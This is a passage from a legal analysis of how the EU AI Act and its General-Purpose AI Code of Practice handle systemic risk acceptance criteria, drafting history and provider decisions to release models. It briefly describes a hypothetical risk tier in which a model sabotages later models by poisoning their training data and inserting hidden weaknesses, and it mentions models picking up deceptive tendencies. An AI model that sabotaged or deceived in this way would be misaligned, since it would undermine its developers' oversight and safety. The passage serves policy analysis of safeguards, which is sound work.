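| One attack in 250 succeeds, and a cheap filter would halve that | The provider may release the model | The provider must add the filter first |
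| One attack in 50 succeeds, and no affordable safeguard is left | The provider must hold the model back | The provider may release the model |

The second row is open to challenge, because withholding the model is also a precaution. It means sacrificing revenue and whatever good the model would have done. Where the danger is mass casualties, that sacrifice might well not be grossly disproportionate, and the provider would then have to withhold the model. But reaching that conclusion involves weighing the model's whole risk against its whole benefit, which is more than the simple version of the test requires.

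The British regulator also supplemented the test with limits. Guidance issued by the Health and Safety Executive in 2001 treats a yearly risk of death of about one in 1,000 for workers, and one in 10,000 for the public, as the most that is normally tolerable. Above those levels, the expense of making an activity safer does not justify continuing it. The best-developed version of a standard without a limit has therefore acquired one in practice. Unlike under the Code, a public body chose that limit.

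The wording of Article 55 is also a problem for reading this standard into it. Article 9(5) requires providers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce risks as far as is technically feasible, but the legislators left that phrase out of Article 55. If the omission of acceptance criteria from Article 55 counts against reading them into it, the omission of this phrase counts against the alternative standard too.

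### The comparison with the Digital Services Act

The other candidate is the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, which used the notion of systemic risk before the AI Act did. As Palumbo explains, its Article 34 requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and its Article 35 requires them to adopt measures against the risks they find. Those measures must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The assessment must consider severity and probability, the same two factors as in Article 56(2)(d) of the AI Act. Neither article requires a platform to define acceptable risk or to switch off a service that exceeds it.

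Palumbo sees the two regimes as versions of one regulatory model, with the company as risk manager and the Commission as sole supervisor. If that is right, Article 55 can work the same way. The provider assesses the risk and takes measures, and the Commission judges whether the measures were good enough.

Such a regime can still stop a product. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok for failing to submit a risk assessment before launching a version of its app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and in August it gave a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU, without anyone having to establish how much addictive design would have been acceptable.

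The analogy holds well for the wording but less well for the circumstances. A platform is already running when it makes its yearly assessment. If its measures turn out too weak, it can tighten them the next year, and much of the harm builds up slowly enough for that to help. A developer about to publish the parameters of a model that could help to make a biological weapon has only one chance to get its measures right. The Digital Services Act also requires independent auditors to check the platforms' work every year, while Article 55 requires no such audit. Without auditors or criteria, the AI Office would have little basis for judging a provider's compliance beyond the provider's own account of what it did.

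"Effective" is also a difficult term, because a measure can only be effective relative to some aim. When Palumbo wrote, the Commission had published guidance on mitigating systemic risks only for elections, so platforms had to set the aim themselves for most risks. The comparison is still strong evidence that a duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk can function without a duty to define what is acceptable.

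### Whether a company's own limits permit too much

The opposite concern is that acceptance criteria require less than Article 55 does. The first row of the table above is an example. Point (b) covers "possible systemic risks" and makes no exception for risks the provider considers acceptable. Yet the Code's assessment cycle calls for further mitigations only if the signatory finds a risk unacceptable. A signatory whose model passes at one attack in 250 could claim that it need not install the filter. If Article 55 requires every reasonable measure, the Code would then allow the signatory to leave in place a risk that the law requires it to reduce.

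Samwald and colleagues included some protection against this. Commitment 5 calls for appropriate safety mitigations throughout the model's lifecycle, and signatories are to interpret every measure in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The chapter also states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The AI Office could therefore tell a signatory that it had followed the Code as written and met its own criteria but still fallen short of Article 55, if the Office were willing to do so.

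Several scholars worry more generally about how much the law leaves to companies. Carey argues that the Act already leaves providers key decisions about what systemic risk is. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) say the Code clarifies the duty to mitigate but warn that extensive provider discretion could weaken the constraints on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Delegated Powers Political Choices*, a post on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, describes companies and the Commission as joint risk managers with "very wide discretion" over values that the legislation never defines.

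Palumbo objects on constitutional grounds that the systemic risk rules let companies and the Commission make choices that should have stayed with the legislators. The EU's Treaties reserve essential political choices for the legislature, and since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958 the Court of Justice has limited how far the institutions can hand discretionary power to outside bodies. Deciding how much danger to the public is tolerable looks very much like an essential political choice. EU courts prefer to interpret a law so that it complies with the Treaties where they can, so this is a reason not to read Article 55 as authority for a company to set society's tolerance of risk.

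Palumbo's objection is a weaker reason for dropping the criteria. Without them, a provider still decides how much risk to leave in its model, but nobody outside the company sees the standard it used. If the provider writes down a criterion and justifies it, the AI Office can dispute it. The objection therefore applies more to the vagueness of Article 55 than to Commitment 4, and the obvious remedy would be for a public authority to set a limit. The rules for high-risk systems do not set one either. Article 9(5) does not specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and in practice the provider usually does.

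### Whether the duty applies before release

Measure 4.2 covers a model's development as well as its release and use. Point (b) appears to support this, since it extends the duty to risks that "may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model, as reproduced in Springlex's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024). But under Article 2(8) the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is placed on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) likewise excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point, and according to recital 97 the obligations should apply once a model is on the market. In April 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) named the Act's relevance during development as one of the doubts facing companies trying to prepare.

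In its guidelines, the European Commission nevertheless applies the duty from the large pre-training run onward, relying on recitals 114 and 115, which refer to the entire lifecycle. It does not explain there how this fits with Article 2(8).

One way to reconcile the provisions is to treat "development" as a source of risk, such as tampering with the training data or a tendency to deceive that the model picked up. The duty would begin at release and require the provider to deal with dangers that arose earlier. This reading gives every provision some effect, but it is odd because recital 114 expects the provider to evaluate its model before the first release, which a duty that starts only on release could hardly require.

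The Commission's reading avoids that problem and has some support in Article 52, under which a provider may have to notify the Commission of a model before training starts. At least one duty in the chapter on general-purpose models therefore applies before the model exists, which suggests that a model in training is not wholly outside the Act.

The disagreement matters little for an ordinary release, since on either view the provider must have done the work by launch day. It matters a great deal for a training run that the provider might have to halt, and for a model that the company uses only internally. Under recital 97, the obligations should not apply where a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer whose unreleased model writes code for the next one could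 rely on this exemption. The Commission could answer that building the next product is essential to providing it. Both positions are arguable.

The Code may not close the gap. Measure 4.2 has no exemption for research or internal use, but the chapter defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and the Act's definition prevails for any term that Article 3 defines. A signatory could argue that this brings the Act's exclusion for research and prototyping into the Code, so Measure 4.2 does not cover a model that the signatory never intends to release. The drafters' repeated references to development and the entire lifecycle suggest that they meant to cover such models.

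### How strong the arguments are

Specialists do not treat questions of this kind as settled. Christoph Winter, general editor of the first scholarly commentary devoted to these rules, said that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation" (Institute for Law & AI, *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, 2026).

The strongest argument for criteria is the one from the stopping point. Under that argument, any provider, signatory or not, would find it hard to refuse to explain why it considered the remaining risk low enough. The argument does not go as far as requiring measurable tiers or a limit fixed in advance. The best support for those is the word "assess" read together with Article 56(2)(d). That support is moderate, and makes Commitment 4 a reasonable way of carrying out Article 55 but not the only one. Recital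 114 adds little except on timing.

On the other side, the contrast with Article 9(5) deserves weight, although less than if the two provisions had been drafted together. The Digital Services Act is probably stronger evidence against the claim that criteria are legally necessary, because a very similar duty operates there without them. The objection that a ban on proceeding is a new duty is stronger than either, since it holds even if providers must have criteria. Article 93 is close to neutral, because it shows that some risks bar a model from the market but does not settle whether the provider must act before the Commission does.

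Criteria that providers set for themselves permit too much risk wherever a cheap safeguard remains unused. Both tests should therefore apply, so that a provider must meet its own limit and also take any reasonable measure that would reduce risk further. Nothing in the Code prevents the AI Office from reading it that way. The duty to stop during development has the weakest legal basis. It depends on recitals and on guidelines that do not bind providers, and an express exclusion in Article 2 weighs against it.

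## Who wrote the Code and where the idea of risk thresholds came from

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code between October 2024 and July 2025, in a process that the AI Office designed and supervised. Article 55 does not explicitly impose a duty to define acceptable risk, so the drafters of Commitment 4 had to take the idea from elsewhere. Before drafting began, sixteen AI companies had already promised two governments that they would set thresholds for intolerable risk.

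### How the AI Office organised the drafting

On 30 July 2024, two days before the AI Act entered into force, the AI Office invited companies, civil society organisations and academics to take part in drafting the Code, and opened a public consultation. One of its three sections asked how providers should classify, assess and mitigate systemic risks. The consultation closed on 18 September with 427 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary online on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

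The AI Office divided the participants into four working groups. Group 1 covered transparency and copyright. The other three worked on the rules for systemic risk. Group 2 covered risk identification and assessment, group 3 covered technical mitigation, and group 4 covered internal risk management and governance.

This division split the acceptance criteria between two groups, because deciding whether a risk is acceptable comes at the end of assessment and determines how much mitigation is needed. The first draft put the tiers in group 2's part and the decision whether to develop or deploy a model in group 3's.

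The choice of groups also widened the subject beyond Article 55, which mentions only assessing and mitigating systemic risks. In its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), the European AI Office asked group 4 to "operationalise risk management" inside companies. Risk management covers tolerating risks as well as reducing them, and the AI Office put the term in the drafters' instructions before appointing any of them.

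The AI Office planned three rounds of drafting but held four rounds of feedback, because the chairs consulted again between the third draft and the final text. In each round, participants could comment at online meetings and in writing. They had two weeks to comment on the first draft. The chairs also met the AI Board and a working group of the European Parliament.

Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, and other participants criticised this arrangement. The AI Office scheduled the first workshop for 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. Other participants mostly met the chairs in plenary sessions, where few of them could speak, although the chairs were free to meet separately with anyone who asked. The AI Office justified the workshops by saying that the Code was mainly addressed to providers, and it promised to keep the other participants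 informed, for example by circulating minutes.

In late 2024 the European Commission listed the subjects that the Code should not cover, including the Act's key definitions, the computing threshold for systemic risk, and fines. Acceptable risk was not on the list. The Commission also said that the Code could contain additional commitments to document information and involve outsiders, as far as providers needed them to comply effectively with the Act. The Commission did not use this early opportunity to rule out acceptance criteria, but nothing it said amounts to approval of them.

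### The chairs and their freedom to decide

Nine of the thirteen experts were responsible for the rules on systemic risk. The European Commission described their positions as follows when it appointed them.

| Group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Matthias Samwald, AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna | Marta Ziosi, Oxford researcher on standards for advanced AI; Alexander Zacherl, systems designer |
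| 3 | Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist at the Université de Montréal | Daniel Privitera, head of the KIRA Center, a Berlin policy institute; Nitarshan Rajkumar, doctoral researcher at Cambridge |
| 4 | Marietje Schaake, Stanford fellow and former Member of the European Parliament | Markus Anderljung, researcher on AI regulation; Anka Reuel, doctoral researcher at Stanford |

None of the nine was a lawyer, and the only lawyers among the thirteen worked on copyright. One was Alexander Peukert, a law professor in Frankfurt who co-chaired the copyright work and has since described the process.

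The other chairs relied on the AI Office for legal advice throughout. Commission lawyers therefore probably saw the note citing Article 55(1) as the basis for Commitment 4, but their opinion of it is not public. The chairs sometimes drafted in ways the Commission did not welcome, so the fact that the note stayed in does not prove that the lawyers agreed with it.

The AI Office chose the chairs for their expertise, independence and ability to run a large process. They were unpaid and had to declare their interests. The Act does not provide for chairs, but Article 56(3) lists independent experts among those who "may support the process". Peukert knows of no other non-legislative EU instrument for which the institutions handed the drafting to independent experts in this way. Industry usually writes the codes of conduct under EU data protection and platform law.

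European standards bodies also give industry a large part in the drafting, but whoever leads a working group must secure consensus. The AI Office asked participants in the Code to "aim to find common ground", but the chairs did not need consensus. According to Peukert, they could adopt rules that some or even most stakeholders rejected, and they did. His group dealt with copyright, so he is a better source on the procedure than on the debates about systemic risk. If the chairs had needed consensus, a single determined group of companies might have been able to keep Commitment 4 out of the Code.

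In practice, the chairs still needed providers to sign the Code, since a voluntary code is of little use if no provider signs it, and they needed the AI Office and the AI Board to find it adequate. The signatures and adequacy findings came within about three weeks of publication. Peukert infers from this speed that the final text already respected the limits each side had set.

### The commitments made in Seoul

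Under Article 56(1), the AI Office must take "international approaches" into account when it facilitates a code. The Office gave one example in its call, the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which the G7 governments issued in October 2023. In that code, the governments ask AI developers to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks, but do not ask them to set thresholds.

A closer precedent is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies made the commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The companies could define the thresholds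 by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or other factors, as long as it was possible to tell whether a model had crossed them.

Most of Commitment 4 has a counterpart in these promises.

| Seoul commitments (2024) | Final Code (2025) |
|---|---|
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Define measurable tiers and describe how they determine whether a risk is acceptable |
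| Explain how the company chose the thresholds | Justify the criteria in the Framework |
| Monitor how close a model is to a threshold | Apply a safety margin |
| Develop and deploy further only if the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
| In the extreme, do not develop or deploy the model at all | Keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary |
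| Explain what part outsiders play, if any, in assessing risks | Report whether outsiders influenced the decision to proceed |

The third row is a looser match than the others, because a company can monitor how close its model is to a threshold without leaving any margin. The companies also agreed in Seoul to take input from their home governments, as appropriate, when setting their thresholds. Under the Code, the signatory sets the levels itself.

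The Seoul commitments were voluntary and unenforceable, but they suggest that the chairs did not invent a new kind of obligation for the industry. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI all made them and later signed the Code. These companies could object to the details of Commitment 4, or to having a regulator check their compliance, but could not very credibly object to the principle that some risks should stop a release.

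At the same summit, 27 countries also agreed in the Seoul Ministerial Statement to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The chairs could have copied those thresholds if they had been ready in time, but when the chairs published their first draft six months later, they were still asking participants whether a "nascent standard or a consensus" on levels existed.

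### Capability thresholds in early company policies

Some of the sixteen companies had adopted thresholds before the summit. AI developers began publishing safety policies of this kind in September 2023, and twelve had done so by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The early versions, which the companies have since revised, were the ones available when work on the Code began.

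Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which came first, paired levels of dangerous capability with the safeguards a model at each level would need. Anthropic committed to pausing if a model reached a level before those safeguards were in place, and to testing for this after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training computation that accounts for improvements in training methods.

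OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It graded each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. After taking safeguards into account, OpenAI would release only models graded medium or below, and would continue developing only those graded high or below. In May 2024 Google DeepMind introduced "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose severe risks without further mitigation.

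These policies and the Code share details that are probably not coincidental. OpenAI's four areas correspond closely to the Code's four specified systemic risks, if autonomy is matched with loss of control and persuasion with harmful manipulation. In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs suggested gathering evidence at every fourfold increase in effective compute, the same interval as in Anthropic's policy. They also described the policies' general method, which is to require certain mitigations if a model has a certain capability.

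The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, published its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) during the drafting of the Code. The brief calls thresholds "an essential element of safety frameworks". It describes a threshold as the point at which a model needs closer inspection and, in some cases, stronger safeguards. This is milder than Measure 4.2, and a company could accept such thresholds and still oppose a rule that made it stop.

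In their early policies, companies said which capabilities would worry them, but not how much harm they would accept, or with what probability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that might accept a 0.01 per cent increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon when it releases a model. No company had published a clear limit in those terms, so it was uncertain whether the companies' capability thresholds kept the risk at an acceptable level.

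### Risk criteria in other industries

Risk managers had dealt with this question long before AI companies did. ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, sets out steps that an organisation can apply to almost anything. The organisation first sets criteria for judging how significant a risk is. It then identifies its risks, analyses them, and evaluates them by comparing the analysis with the criteria. If a risk does not meet the criteria, the organisation treats it, for example by adding safeguards, and checks whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

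The Code's assessment cycle follows almost the same order as the one in ISO 31000. Both leave the level of the criteria to the organisation. But ISO 31000 defines risk by its effect on the organisation's objectives, whereas systemic risks fall mainly on the public.

Regulators often set or recommend the limit where the public bears the danger. Koessler and colleagues give two examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

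The British figures leave a wide band in the middle, where a risk is neither unacceptable nor broadly acceptable. The companies in Seoul promised only to mark the top of that band, the point at which risk becomes intolerable. The Code uses the word "acceptable" and has no middle band. If "acceptable" were read in the British sense, the Code's test would be much stricter than the one in Seoul. But each signatory decides what "acceptable" means, so the choice of word may make no difference.

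Risk specialists use "risk acceptance criteria" to mean any conditions under which an organisation accepts a risk. A criterion can be a numerical limit, but it can also be that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, that the company uses the best available technology, or that the people affected have consented. The Code adds the word "systemic" to this term. For the four specified risks, however, signatories must base their criteria on tiers and cannot rely solely on one of these alternatives to a numerical limit.

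### The research on thresholds for AI

Three researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* in June 2024. A few months later, the AI Office made one of them, Anderljung, a vice-chair of group 4. The paper distinguishes a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, which concerns what the model can do. Risk thresholds are better in principle because they measure what people care about, but capability thresholds are easier to apply because nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI reliably.

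Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using both risk and capability thresholds. A company should first define how much risk is too much, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. For day-to-day decisions, it should rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will accept a rise of at most 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. It estimates that 20 groups a year would try to use its model to carry out such an attack. If the model raised each group's chance of success by 0.005 points, the total rise would be about 0.1 points, just within the limit, so the company would set its capability threshold at that level of help. A stronger model that added 0.05 points per group would raise the total by about one point, ten times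 the limit, and the company would need safeguards that prevented at least nine-tenths of this help.

Commitment 4 requires only the last part of this method. A signatory does not have to start from a limit on harm, although in the example that limit determines where the threshold is set.

The chairs had some reason for caution. Risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce low estimates, and setting them requires weighing harms against benefits and the cost of safeguards. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge both problems and advise using such thresholds to inform decisions rather than dictate them. A post on the OECD's AI policy site with the same title as their paper, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reports that participants at a discussion connected with the Paris AI summit in early 2025 were still struggling to translate between risk and capability thresholds.

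The Code departs further from the paper on who should set the limit, because it does not require regulators to define any thresholds. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment, but consider regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds".

Koessler and colleagues also wrote that risk thresholds "could" ensure that measures are proportionate to the risks, as Article 56(2)(d) requires. A future vice-chair had thus linked thresholds to the AI Act before the drafting began, but as one way of meeting the Act's requirements. The chairs did not cite Article 56(2)(d) as a basis for Commitment 4.

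*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) appeared on 14 November 2024, the same day as the Code's first draft. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 safety measures, including a set of "intolerable risk thresholds" that would immediately halt development or deployment. Between 51 and 78 per cent of the experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that this measure would be effective, and 97 per cent thought it technically feasible.

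This is only modest support for the Code's approach. The experts judged thresholds set by a third party and were to assume competent enforcement, and fewer than one in twelve worked in industry. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the study, was a vice-chair for transparency, but the study began before his appointment and was unrelated to it.

### Which influences are on record

In the opening statement of the first draft, published by the European Commission, the chairs said that their main guide had been the Act, including the instruction in Article 56(1) to consider international approaches. They also mentioned the literature on AI governance, existing EU codes of practice and the experience of the working groups' members. They did not say which source had led them to acceptance criteria.

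The first draft required a tier at which risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". The evidence doesn't show who proposed this tier, but it strongly suggests a link to Seoul. The wording is very close to that of the company commitments, and three vice-chairs had ties to the British government, which co-hosted the summit. Rajkumar had co-founded Britain's AI Safety Institute, Zacherl had helped build the institute's research team, and Anderljung had been seconded to the Cabinet Office.

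The Code resembles the early company policies almost as closely. Ideas from those policies could have reached the text through the chairs' own reading, the consultation or the provider workshops, and the public evidence does not favour any of these routes. The resemblance to ISO 31000 is weaker evidence of borrowing, because so many organisations use the same sequence that the chairs need not have taken it from the standard.

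Anderljung had co-written the most detailed proposal for AI risk thresholds, but he belonged to group 4, and the tiers appeared in group 2's part of the first draft. The groups worked closely together, so he may well have influenced the tiers. Samwald, Ziosi and Zacherl may also have reached the same conclusion without him, since the idea was common among specialists by then.

Each chair signed a confidentiality declaration covering the details of the drafting for five years after publication. Until 10 July 2030, the chairs need the AI Office's written approval to say who suggested the acceptance criteria, who resisted them or what the Commission's lawyers advised. Meanwhile, outsiders can compare the published drafts to see what the chairs changed, but can seldom tell who asked for the change.

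## How the acceptance provisions changed from the first draft to the final text

The chairs published three drafts before the final text and rewrote the acceptance provisions each time. In every draft, a provider had to name in advance a level of risk it considered intolerable or unacceptable. The final text drops this requirement but states directly that a provider may go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable. Between the second draft and the final text, the rule about stopping became stricter, while most of the rules about where to set the limit on risk became looser.

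The chairs made several of the most important changes in the last round, between March and July 2025, and did not explain them. The second and third drafts include short notes in which the chairs explain many of their changes, but the final text has none. In their closing statement, which Zacherl reproduces, the chairs mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but don't connect either to the acceptance provisions.

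### Four texts in eight months

The chairs had to write the early drafts quickly. They based the first, 36 pages long, on the public consultation and a workshop with providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). The draft drew 354 written submissions before comments closed on 28 November 2024, and a 66-page second draft came out three weeks later. In their opening statement to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), the chairs warned that they might have left parts unchanged only because they had not got round to revising them. A provision that survived from November to December therefore did not necessarily have their considered support. They took almost twelve weeks over the next draft, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI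 Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), and another four months over the final text.

The chairs divided the second draft into commitments, measures and key performance indicators, which were numerical targets for checking compliance. They dropped the indicators in the third draft, which had 18 commitments, 16 of them on systemic risk. The final Safety and Security Chapter has ten commitments.

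| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 14 November 2024 | 19 December 2024 | 11 March 2025 | 10 July 2025 |
| Name for the test | Tiers of severity | Risk tiers | Systemic risk acceptance criteria, including tiers | Systemic risk acceptance criteria, including tiers |
| Where the test is | Group 2's part, on risk assessment | Measure 4.2 | Measure II.1.2 | Measure 4.1 |
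| Tier that a provider must define | One that is "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards" | An unacceptable tier for every identified risk | An unacceptable tier for each risk on a fixed list | A tier the model has not reached, for each risk with tiers |
| Decision to proceed | Measure 14 | Commitment 13 | Measure II.1.2 and Commitment II.5 | Measure 4.2 |
| Outside input into the decision | Unclear whether required | Not required, but the provider must disclose it | Not required, but the provider must disclose it | Not required, but the provider must disclose it |

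In the second draft, the chairs brought together in Measures 4.1 to 4.6 requirements that had been scattered across the first draft. The details are easiest to compare from the second draft onwards.

| | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a provider may define tiers | Capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm, expected use, or a mix | Capabilities, behavioural tendencies, harmful outcomes, risk estimates and others, or a mix | Capabilities, with other metrics as an optional addition |
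| What the levels must match | Best practice, international approaches and AI Office guidance, on a common scale where possible | Best practice endorsed by international bodies, or AI Office guidance | No outside benchmark in Measure 4.1 |
| Risk below the unacceptable level | Mitigate it "appropriately", or do not proceed | Reduce it further "as appropriate" | No separate duty |
| Safety margin | Covers whether safeguards are sufficient | Covers the same, but must be "sufficiently wide" | Covers the whole acceptance determination |
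| Forecasts | For every tier not yet reached | For every unreached tier that depends on capabilities | Only for passing the highest tier reached so far |
| Latest date for having a Framework | Before the final training run | Four weeks after notifying the AI Office | Four weeks after notification, and two weeks before release |

"Systemic risk acceptance criteria" became a defined term in the third draft, but the second draft already contained the idea. Its Commitment 9, called "risk evaluation", required a provider to compare its risk analysis with tiers it had defined beforehand and assess at least "whether the level of risk is acceptable". In the third draft, the chairs renamed this step "systemic risk acceptance determination", saying they wanted to clarify how it related to the steps before it.

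In their December notes, the chairs wrote that their main goal for risk identification, analysis and evaluation was to "align closely with existing standards in risk management". They did not name a standard, but the three terms and their order match ISO 31000, so the chairs probably drew on that standard or one like it.

Removing the performance indicators made little difference to this part of the Code. One was the percentage of identified risks for which a provider had defined and explained an unacceptable tier, with a target of 100 per cent. A provider could have met that target by setting tiers so high that no model would ever reach them. In the third draft, the chairs said they had removed a different indicator because it was vulnerable to "specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet the target without serving its purpose.

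### The tier at which a model may not proceed

The first draft required every provider to define a tier at which risk would be intolerable without appropriate safeguards. Because this tier described the model's risk before safeguards, a provider could still release a model that had reached it, as long as its safeguards were good enough. Digital Policy Alert's *Published first draft on General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) likewise describes the draft as encouraging "proportionate mitigations tied to severity tiers".

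In the second draft, the chairs replaced "intolerable" with "unacceptable" without giving a reason. The new word probably changed little, since both mark the point at which a provider must add safeguards or stop. The bigger change was to the qualification after it, which now required a tier to be unacceptable "potentially in the absence of appropriate safety and security mitigations". The word "potentially" allowed a provider to define a tier that was unacceptable only without safeguards, as in the November draft, or one that was unacceptable whatever safeguards it used. The second draft also explicitly required the provider to define and justify such a tier for every risk it had identified.

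The third draft gave an example of each kind, though the chairs stressed that they were illustrating the structure of a tier, not endorsing the content. In the first, a model could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. Before a model reached that tier, the provider would need security meant to hold off state-backed attackers (level SL4 on a scale developed by the research organisation RAND). The chairs added that such security did not yet exist. A provider that adopted this tier would therefore have had to keep its models below it until someone developed the security.

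In the second example, a model sabotaged the development of later models by poisoning their training data and inserting hidden weaknesses into the software that runs them. No safeguard could make this tier acceptable, so the provider's safeguards had to prevent the model from reaching it, for instance by monitoring the model and training it differently.

The third draft was also looser than the second in that it required tiers only for a fixed list of risks. For any other risk, a provider still needed acceptance criteria but could choose another form. The chairs explained that tiers might not suit every risk, as participants had told them, and kept this exception in the final text.

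The third draft closed a gap by requiring a provider to describe how it would judge a risk unacceptable independently of the risk tiers it had defined as unacceptable. Without this requirement, a provider could have argued that a model below those tiers was acceptable by definition, even if other evidence showed that it was dangerous.

The final text does not require a provider to call any tier unacceptable. A Framework can therefore set out a series of tiers with increasingly demanding safeguards, but none at which the provider would have to stop.

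Dropping the "unacceptable" label makes it harder for outsiders to see where a company's limit is. Under any of the drafts, someone reading a Framework could look for the unacceptable tier and compare it with test results to see how close the model was. Under the final text, the reader has to work out the limit from the tiers, the safeguards and the provider's reasoning together. The change also makes the text more accurate, because a model that reached a tier that was unacceptable only without safeguards could still proceed if it had them. The chairs may have dropped the label for that reason, but they did not say so.

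The final text also lets providers give the AI Office less detail about their safeguards in the full version of the Framework than the drafts did. The third draft required providers to describe the safeguards for each tier in as much detail as the science allowed, along with the conditions under which those safeguards could be expected to fail. If no safeguard existed for a tier, providers had to say so where appropriate. The final text requires only a high-level description of the safeguards that each tier calls for.

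### From describing a limit to respecting it

While the tier lost its label, the duty to stop became more direct. The second draft required a provider to describe in its Framework the conditions under which it would not continue to develop or deploy a model. The provider would have been bound by those conditions, since it had also committed to implementing the Framework, but it wrote them itself. It could therefore have chosen an undemanding condition, such as stopping only if its board concluded that a risk was unacceptable and that nothing could be done about it.

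In the third draft, the provider still had to describe such conditions. Commitment II.5 separately required it to compare its risk analysis with its acceptance criteria and to use the comparison "to inform the decision" on whether to proceed, but the comparison did not have to settle that decision. The corresponding commitment in the final text is firmer, because the provider must decide "based on" the acceptance determination. Measure 4.2 allows the provider to proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

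This is stricter than the second draft in two ways. First, the rule is in the Code, so a provider cannot weaken it by writing narrow conditions into its Framework. The provider can still weaken the criteria that trigger the rule, so the gain is smaller than the wording suggests.

The final text also treats uncertainty differently. In the second draft, published in December, the main condition for not proceeding was that safeguards were too weak to keep a risk below an unacceptable level. The final text requires the provider to determine that the risk is acceptable before proceeding. If a company's tests for biological risks gave contradictory results, it could have argued under the second draft that nobody had shown the risk to be unacceptable. Under Measure 4.2 of the final text, it has to run more tests or add safeguards until it can justify a finding that the risk is acceptable.

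The second draft, published in December, already allowed a provider to resume work after a halt once it had added safeguards and reassessed the risk, and the final text keeps this rule. In the second and third drafts, the plan for taking a model out of use did not have to cover models whose parameters the provider had openly released. The final text drops this exception and lists withdrawal and recall as possible steps for any model, although neither would achieve much for openly released ones.

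In a note to the second draft, the chairs said they had clarified that a provider need not involve anyone else in its decision and had only to disclose if and when it would take outside input, including from governments. They linked this to the commitments companies had made in Seoul. In the third draft, they planned a recital explaining that a provider that disclosed nothing would be taken to have had no outside input. Providers have therefore kept sole control of the decision in every text since December.

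Providers also gained some freedom in how they report their decisions to develop or deploy a model. Measure 13.8 of the first draft required the report on a model to match what the company had used internally to make the decision. Some participants objected that company lawyers might start to demand strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. The chairs removed the requirement in the second draft and asked instead for the reasoning behind the decision. The change was probably sensible, since discouraging staff from investigating risks would have undermined the rest of the Code. But it also makes it easier for a company to give the AI Office tidier reasons than the ones it acted on.

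### Who decides where the limit lies

In the first draft, the chairs only asked whether a common standard for risk levels existed. Under the second draft, providers were to define their risk tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale" where possible. The tiers also had to align with best practice and international approaches and follow any AI Office guidance, including guidance on which level of risk was unacceptable.

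That last provision would have let the AI Office set the limit itself. If it had issued guidance that, for example, a model that enabled untrained people to make a nerve agent was unacceptable, signatories would have had to use that limit.

The chairs removed the common scale in the third draft, explaining that it contradicted the flexibility providers had to define tiers in different ways. This was a fair point at the time, because if one company defined its cyber tier by a test score and another by expected damage in euros, nobody could have placed the two on a single scale.

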